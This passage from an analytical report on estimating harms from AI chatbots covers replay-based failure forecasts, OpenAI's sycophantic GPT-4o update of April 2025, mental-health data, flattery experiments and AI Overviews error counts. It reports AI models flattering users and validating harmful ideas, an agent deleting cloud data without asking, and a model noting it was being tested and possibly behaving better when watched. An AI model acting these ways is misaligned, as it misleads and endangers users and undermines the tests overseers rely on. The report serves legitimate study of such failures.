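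The simulation did not beat a much cruder forecast, which assumes that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change the most, so it can't use the simulation only for those categories.

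The forecast and the observed rate both depend on the same grader, so a close match between them doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If it wrongly flags 5 acceptable replies in every 100,000, both will be too high by about 5 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, the observed rate of unsafe help with self-harm was only 3.7 per 100,000, so even a very low false-alarm rate could account for all of it. OpenAI had validated its graders, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

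OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The company sampled about 200,000 conversations for each of the three older models, and a sample of that size contains on average one failure at that rate. At an illustrative 3 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 15,000 times a day.

Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind once it had appeared ten times in their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, so they could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, or 86,000 a day at the same illustrative volume. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. To find it, a developer needs tests designed to provoke it or a very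 large first stage of release.

Replaying conversations is harder when the model acts as an agent, because another AI system has to imitate the files and services the agent would use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It raised no flags at the highest level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

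By the rule of three, that clean result rules out only rates above about 1 in 18,000, and only if the grader would have recognised such a plan. There is little evidence on whether it would, because every flag at this level outside synthetic tests has been a false alarm. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the simulated rates are too low. The gap between the two models stayed about the same after excluding tasks in which either mentioned a test.

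### Auditing with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they can instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in actual ChatGPT use.

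Ninety-five percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. An outsider who estimated 1,000 failures a day this way would have to allow for anything from about 90 to 11,000. In a comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

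For failures that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for other categories. WildChat has little such material, and about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which can reveal, for example, that it was less certain than its answer suggested. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty.

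OpenAI could calculate these errors only because it had private data to compare with. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. But estimating total harm requires a failure rate, which a ranking doesn't provide. An outsider can use WildChat to measure a rate for another company's model but can't tell how far it is from the rate in actual use unless that company publishes its own figures.

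## Counting who was exposed: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

To turn a failure rate into a total, an estimator also has to know how many people used the system while it had the fault. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a useful example because OpenAI published the dates and the fault reached almost everyone who used the default model, GPT-4o. OpenAI had added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and had revised it several times since.

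### Release and repair

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched user feedback and other early signals for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

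Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's first message. The change was quick to make and, according to the company, removed much of the harm. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, guessed that OpenAI had deleted an instruction to match the user's "vibe", though the company had not confirmed this. The next day, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

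### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI refines its models partly by having them write replies, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and adjusting the models to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The models' behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

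An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The individual scores haven't changed, but training now pushes the model towards flattery wherever a similar choice comes up.

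OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

### Why the tests looked good

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on stored sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

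The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new model and developers compare their reactions with those of people using the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

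Flattery can improve both of those results. The A/B test therefore relied on much the same kind of user approval that the reward signal had weighted too heavily, so it could not correct that error. Testing ten times as many people would have left this bias in place and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

In the remaining check, experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. OpenAI says that some of them thought it seemed slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI put good test metrics ahead of the unease of a few experts, a decision it later described as "the wrong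 call".

Users then exposed the fault within about two days. Their number probably helped, because even if few people post about a problem, a large enough user base produces many posts. If 1 user in 10,000 complains publicly, a test on 10,000 people produces one complaint, while a release to 100 million produces 10,000. This partly supports iterative deployment, since users found what the testers had missed and OpenAI fixed it quickly. But nearly all users had the faulty version by then, which a slower, staged release would have prevented.

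### From weekly users to user-days

A user-day is one person using a system on one day. If the number of users is fairly steady, exposure is:

user-days = users per day × share of them with the faulty version × days until repair

OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The daily average could therefore have been anywhere from 71 million, if each person used it on only one day a week, to 500 million, if everyone used it every day. Nerds Chalk's *Google Reveals Gemini AI Has 350 Million Monthly Users Amid Court Testimony* (2025) reports Google's estimate, from an antitrust case, that ChatGPT had 160 million daily users in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries refer to "hundreds of millions". The estimates below therefore assume that the average weekly user was active 2 to 3.5 days a week.

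| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Users per day | 143 million | 250 million |
| Share using the updated GPT-4o | 70% | 100% |
| Days until repair | 2.5 | 5 |
| Exposure | 250 million user-days | 1.25 billion user-days |

The share is a guess because some users chose models other than GPT-4o, the default. The low figure for days covers half of Friday and the whole weekend, assuming the new system prompt fully fixed the problem. The high figure covers Thursday to Monday, assuming the prompt had no effect. The true figure may be nearer the low end, because the update was fully in place mainly over a weekend, when people probably use ChatGPT less for work and school.

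The two estimates differ by a factor of 5. The number of days accounts for a factor of 2, more than either of the other inputs. That number depends mostly on whether a partly corrected model still counts as faulty, so better user statistics would not settle it. Each further day of delay would have added between 100 and 250 million user-days.

One person can account for several user-days, so the number of people exposed may be smaller than the number of user-days. In the low estimate, it could be anywhere from 100 million, if the same people used the faulty version every day, to 250 million, if each person used it on only one day. In the high estimate, it is between 250 million and about 500 million. Counting user-days also leaves out how long each person spent with ChatGPT, which understates heavy users' share of the exposure.

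### What people documented, and what nobody counted

There is good evidence that the updated model validated bad ideas. In a Reddit example that Willison cites, it called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius", and according to the user it recommended investing $30,000. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI admitted that the replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous" and that such behaviour could raise mental health concerns.

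These failures are not evidence of harm. The person pretending to have an eating disorder was in no danger from the reply, although someone who really had one might have received the same reply and believed it.

Nobody has published a count of people hurt by the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, but the reporting did not tie these cases to the April version. OpenAI could not easily count the people harmed because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

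The exposure estimate can still be used to calculate how many people the update would have harmed at an assumed rate. If 1 user-day in 10 million led to a serious harm that would not otherwise have happened, the update harmed between 25 and 125 people. At 1 in a million, the range is 250 to 1,250. No available evidence favours either rate over the other, or over zero. Estimating the actual rate would require experiments on how sycophancy affects people and data on how many users were already in distress.

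### A shift in ordinary replies

A failure rate per conversation suits rare, serious faults. It describes the April update poorly because the update changed the tone of ordinary replies. The number of those replies that count as failures depends on how much flattery the person making the estimate accepts.

Suppose a grader scores every reply for flattery, the scores follow a bell curve, and an update raises them all by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). If 16% of replies were mildly sycophantic before, 31% are now, about twice as many. Replies bad enough to have been 1 in 1,000 become about 1 in 210, nearly five times as common. Replies that were 1 in a million become about 1 in 95,000, a tenfold increase. A developer who reported only that mild sycophancy had doubled would be accurate but would omit the much larger proportional increase in the most dangerous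 replies. Real scores may not follow a bell curve at the extremes, and OpenAI has not said how large the shift was.

A general shift is also far easier to detect than a rare failure. With a reliable grader and varied questions, comparing about 65 replies from each version would detect a shift of half a standard deviation 80% of the time. OpenAI could have caught the April fault with a very small test for sycophancy, but its launch process did not include one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed such a test in 2022.

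Multiplying user-days by the average change in harm per user-day makes more sense for a fault like this. That change has to be measured against a baseline, and the obvious one, the version OpenAI restored, had a similar fault.

### The version that came back

The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

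Comparing HH only with GG leaves out whatever harm the two had in common. That comparison is right for judging the decision to release HH, but estimating the total harm from sycophancy in GPT-4o requires a comparison with a model that does not flatter people.

GG may well have done more total harm than HH. It had been in use for about four weeks when HH replaced it. At the daily numbers in the table, that is 2.8 to 7 billion user-days, roughly 6 to 11 times the exposure to HH. If a day of using GG was a sixth to an eleventh as harmful as a day of using HH, GG would have done as much harm in those four weeks as HH did. GG then became the default again, and GPT-4o remained the default until August, although OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

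Public complaints did little to protect users from the milder fault. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The senders thought this was wonderful, and OpenAI took much longer to recognise the problem than it did when users mocked HH.

### Attachment and retirement

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the changes in GPT-5 were meant to reduce sycophancy. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend.

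OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o after protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said these users liked the model's warmth and wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

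Fortune (2026) converted that share into about 100,000 people by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. That assumption is probably too low, since Google's estimate was already 160 million almost a year earlier. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, who numbered about 800 million by late 2025, the count would be about 800,000. These people had deliberately chosen GPT-4o, many of them for its manner, so a rate of harm measured on average users might not apply to them. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that developers could also keep using the model in their own products, outside ChatGPT.

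### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy led to his suicide, after conversations that began in September 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update cannot have contributed to his death.

Seven more plaintiffs or families sued on 6 November. Their lawyers petitioned for the eight cases to be handled together, stating that all eight concerned GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. The petition accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate the eight cases and four later ones. This procedural decision did not address whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

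The timing isn't necessarily evidence against the April update, because there are other explanations for it. GG was in use for longer, and the number of ChatGPT users was growing quickly. The lawyers also had a reason to stress what the cases had in common, because they wanted a court to combine them. Some of the claims go back to the original launch of GPT-4o. In a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch before Google.

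The dates when a person used ChatGPT can show how much of that use involved a particular version. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) describes the case of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025 at 24. Her mother alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her suicidal thoughts and that its safety systems failed to intervene over 18 months. If Carrier used it daily for those 18 months, she could have used HH on at most 5 of about 550 days, or less than 1%. This doesn't rule the update out, because a few days can matter a great deal to someone in a crisis, but only her conversation logs could connect it to her death.

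By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, filed three more that month and expected them to join the San Francisco proceeding. Levy (2026) reports that eight states also sued over ChatGPT in general, not just GPT-4o. They allege, among other things, that it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them.

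The number of lawsuits is a poor estimate of how many people were harmed, because some allegations may prove false and many people who are harmed never sue. The San Francisco cases could eventually produce better evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to obtain terabytes of electronic records, which might show which version of GPT-4o each person was using and when.

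## Estimating what a chatbot adds to mental distress and poor judgment

OpenAI published figures in October 2025 that are a better starting point than the number of lawsuits. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

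Some people belong to more than one group, so the combined total could be from 1.2 million to nearly 3 million. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, partly because it accepts some false alarms to detect more real cases.

These are counts of people in apparent distress, not of failures or injuries. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan to kill themselves is one of the 1.2 million whether the reply gets them to call a friend or makes things worse. Many of these people would have been just as distressed if ChatGPT had never existed. Attachment is a partial exception, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but a person who neglects their friends for a chatbot may already have been withdrawing from them.

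### The missing failure rate

Estimating how many people in distress ChatGPT failed requires knowing what share of its replies fell short. OpenAI reported how much that share dropped after it updated the default model in October 2025, but did not report the share itself.

| | Drop in poor replies in ordinary use | Test score before | Test score after | Drop in poor replies on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
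| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% | 97% | 94% |

A 65% drop could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If the reduced rates applied to the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, 42,000 people a week would get a poor reply in the first case and 420 in the second.

The test scores can't reliably fill the gap, because they come from the same kind of deliberately difficult tests that made the estimate of 4 million failed conversations unreliable. In a later system card, OpenAI describes its test conversations as close to a "worst case", typically very long and seeded with bad replies from earlier models. A score of 91% on suicide and self-harm means that 9% of the test replies failed. Applying that rate to 1.2 million people a week gives 108,000, but only by assuming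 that replies fail as often in ordinary use as in the tests.

The last column, calculated from the scores, gives another reason for caution. For suicide and self-harm, poor replies fell by about the same proportion in the tests as in ordinary use. In the other two areas they fell by a larger proportion in the tests, so no single correction factor would convert a test score into a rate for ordinary use.

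Even a published failure rate would depend on who graded the replies. Clinicians OpenAI asked to judge replies to serious mental health conversations agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

### Are ChatGPT's users more distressed than other people?

Official surveys find that distress is common. In the 2023 US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults reported seriously considering suicide in the past year, and about 1.4% had made a plan. England's 2014 Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey found that about 0.7% of adults had a psychotic disorder in the past year. OpenAI's figures of 0.15% and 0.07% look reassuring because they are roughly a tenth of the survey rates for suicide plans and psychotic disorder.

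Most of that difference could come from comparing a weekly rate with a yearly one. If everyone who made a suicide plan during the year was at risk for just one week, about 0.03% of adults would be at risk in any given week, and the rate among ChatGPT's users would look five times higher than average. If the risk lasted five or six weeks, the two rates would match. The surveys don't show which duration is closer to the truth.

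The definitions also differ. A survey asks everyone the question, but OpenAI can detect only what people choose to type, so it will miss someone with schizophrenia who uses ChatGPT only for recipes. OpenAI's first category is broader in one respect, because it includes mania, which the English figure for psychotic disorder does not fully cover. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world and include teenagers.

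Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show what ChatGPT had caused, because distressed people seek it out, and so a harmless chatbot could still have unusually troubled users. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that as many as 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. The figure is 22% for those aged 18 to 21, who are in the peak years for a first episode of psychosis.

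### What randomized trials can detect

The clearest way to measure the harm a chatbot adds is to assign people at random to use one or not, so that the two groups differ only by chance in how distressed they were beforehand. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks while the other played word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. But the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks, which could be a good sign or could mean that the chatbot left them wanting company.

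Surveys of people who choose to use companion chatbots often find worse outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users at two points in time, found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites several studies that link companion use to greater loneliness, and others in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Lonely people are more likely to want a companion, so the trial is better evidence about cause. But it tested only ten minutes of use a day for three weeks, far less than the heaviest users' habits.

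Trials of chatbots built for therapy have found benefits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, published in November 2026, pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants. Depression scores ended 0.40 standard deviations lower in the chatbot groups (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62), while anxiety hardly changed. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, an earlier analysis of 18 studies, found improvements of 0.26 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety.

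Many of the comparison groups in those 18 studies received a book, a place on a waiting list or nothing. That makes the chatbots look better than they would if compared with a therapist, but it is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no help. It is less clear how far the results apply to ChatGPT or Claude, which were not designed as therapy and are used without a programme or time limit.

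None of these trials could have detected a rare harm. The four-week ChatGPT trial by Phang and colleagues had 981 participants. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, fewer than one would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a typical week. If ChatGPT doubled that rate, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in a single week. If ChatGPT raised the rate by a tenth, tens of thousands more people would be affected worldwide, but a trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

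Only a company with a very popular chatbot could run a trial that large. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT on random groups of users and now has detectors for signs of distress, so it could check whether one version leaves more people in distress than another. This comparison would not measure the effect of using ChatGPT compared with not using it.

### Withdrawing a model

When a company replaces a model for everyone at once, researchers can compare the same people before and after. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 allowed this kind of comparison, as did GPT-4o's release. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as using it for mental health support or growing attached to it, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o came out. Hardly anyone was discussing the issue publicly then, so news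 coverage probably doesn't explain the start of the rise. But the number of posts depends on who uses Reddit and what they choose to share, and people who post about emotional support may be benefiting from it.

The effects of withdrawing a model are harder to interpret because losing it can itself be distressing. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users took the change as equivalent to their companion's death. Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o called it a companion and a substitute for a therapist, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

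Suppose distress rises for a month after a company withdraws a model, then settles below its old level. The lower level suggests that the model had been doing harm. The month of added distress is a further harm, because people would not have grieved for a model they had never used. If researchers stopped measuring after that month, they would conclude that the model had been protecting people. A company could get a clearer answer by withdrawing a model from randomly chosen groups at different times and following all of them for several months.

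### What health records contain

An advantage of health records is that a clinician has examined the person. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers looked for mentions of AI in the notes of people with a psychotic disorder, then read those notes to see what part the AI had played. The notes of 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

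Of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who used chatbots without harm and 29% of those with delusions about AI. Chatbots may be especially risky when an illness is just beginning. Clinicians may also ask first-episode patients more questions about recent events, and so hear more about chatbots.

Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases and had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18. For those 18, an estimator should count as added harm only the extent to which the episode was worse or longer than it would have been without the chatbot.

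A Danish search of records from nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, summarised in Aarhus University's *New research*, found 38 who seemed to have been harmed by chatbot use, or about 0.07%. That is five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish researchers also counted effects on suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania. Some patients used chatbots constructively, to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, called the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg because a case enters the records only if a patient mentions the chatbot and somebody writes it down. He also thought that part of the increase over time came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

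Bergson and colleagues say that their figure of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because their figure is the share of patients over more than three years whose illness a chatbot appeared to worsen, while OpenAI's are the shares of users and messages that showed signs of illness from any cause.

Neither set of records can establish cause. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* points out that symptoms may drive people to unhealthy chatbot use, which then makes the symptoms worse. A person who is becoming manic may stop sleeping and talk to ChatGPT all night, so heavy use would come before a hospital admission even if it didn't contribute to it.

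Chat logs could help establish the order of events, such as whether a delusion appeared before the chatbot first endorsed it. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. To measure added harm, they would also need the records of similar patients who didn't use chatbots.

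### From potential to action in Claude conversations

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations comes closer to counting failures, because it graded what Claude did as well as how the user seemed. A small model first discarded conversations with no bearing on people's beliefs, values or decisions, such as routine coding. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest.

The three severe rates describe different things. The 1 in 1,300 rate, for severe potential for distorted beliefs, covers conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. The 1 in 2,100 rate covers conversations in which users systematically handed their moral judgments to Claude, and the 1 in 6,000 rate covers those in which they handed over many of their decisions. The last two depend as much on the user's behaviour as on Claude's. Anthropic found that users usually asked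 for this kind of help, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely objected to the answer.

Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case graded as severe would still count as within one level. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential, so if the model graded one in ten moderate cases as severe, about half of the cases it graded as severe would actually be moderate.

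The researchers found evidence that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. That is about one tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about one fiftieth of those with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions. Some users ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or moved house.

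Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, but the rates could also be too high as estimates of added harm, since some users might have done the same without Claude.

Because users tend to approve of such conversations, Anthropic also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not reduce the share of replies that encouraged users to hand over their judgment, or increase it much. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started giving ratings.

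### Testing the figure of 76,000 conversations a day

Press coverage turned the study into an estimate for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* said that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users and that, "at the measured rates", about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues had calculated that number for a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

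For ChatGPT, 100 million conversations a day is almost certainly too low. Its 800 million weekly users would have 114 million conversations a day even if each had only one a week. At Claude's rate, 87,000 of those would be severe. If each user had ten conversations a week, 870,000 a day would be severe.

Claude's rate may not apply to ChatGPT either. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with 8% or more of conversations about relationships. ChatGPT's rate could be higher if its users talk more about their personal lives and less about code. Its models also behave differently, and could be better or worse than Claude at challenging a delusion. If ChatGPT's rate is between a third and three times Claude's, the range widens to between 29,000 and 2.6 million conversations a day.

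The figure of 76,000 is therefore within the plausible range, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence the figure is accurate. The figure also counts conversations rather than people.

### How flattery changes people's judgment

Sycophancy was the most common route to distorted beliefs in the Claude study, and experiments can test its effects directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do, and found that they did so 49% more often than humans. The team also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, using only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

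The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot set up to either support or criticise them. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference in ratings between those who got support and those who got criticism.

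| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, though still substantial for one short conversation. Its confidence intervals imply differences of about 0.6 standard deviations in participants' belief that they were right and 0.25 in their willingness to repair the relationship. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either rating. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

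Participants also rated the flattering replies higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser. These results are consistent with the approval ratings in the Claude study, but they are much better evidence that flattery itself makes people favor an adviser, because participants were randomly assigned.

The experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so the effect may fade by the time people next see the person they quarrelled with. There is some evidence that people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation with it. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

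Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral group, which is a harder problem for estimating added harm. They explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as support. The results therefore show what a developer could gain by making a chatbot less sycophantic, but not whether people would be better off without the chatbot.

Whether a chatbot reduces or increases apologies depends on how many people would have apologised without it, which nobody has measured. Suppose 200,000 people who are in the wrong ask a chatbot about a quarrel each day, and it sides with 51% of them. If the letters are a guide to what people really do, 50% of the 102,000 it supports will apologise, as will 75% of the 98,000 it criticises, for a total of 124,500 apologies. If 70% of the 200,000 would have apologised without consulting it, the chatbot prevents 15,500 apologies a day.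 If only 55% would have, it adds 14,500. The break-even point is about 62%.

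## Estimating harm from wrong factual and medical answers

Factual questions should be easier to study than quarrels, because a researcher can look up the right answer. But the most widely reported total for wrong AI answers combines an error rate from one set of questions with a count of quite different questions. That total is for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results.

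The New York Times asked the AI startup Oumi to test the accuracy of Google's AI overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI built to test AI models. The overviews gave the right answer 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. In its article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Times put Google's volume at more than 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

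### Redoing the sum

A 9% error rate across 5 trillion searches a year gives 450 billion wrong answers, or about 51 million an hour. TechSpot got 57 million an hour by rounding the error rate up to 10%. Both figures assume that every search shows an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of searches do, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year.

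That assumption was close to two estimates from July 2026 reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). The analytics firm Similarweb estimated 43%, and its competitor Semrush estimated 48%.

| Error rate | Searches showing an overview | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 500 billion | 57 million |
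| 9% | 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 9% | 50% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 9% | 43% | 194 billion | 22 million |

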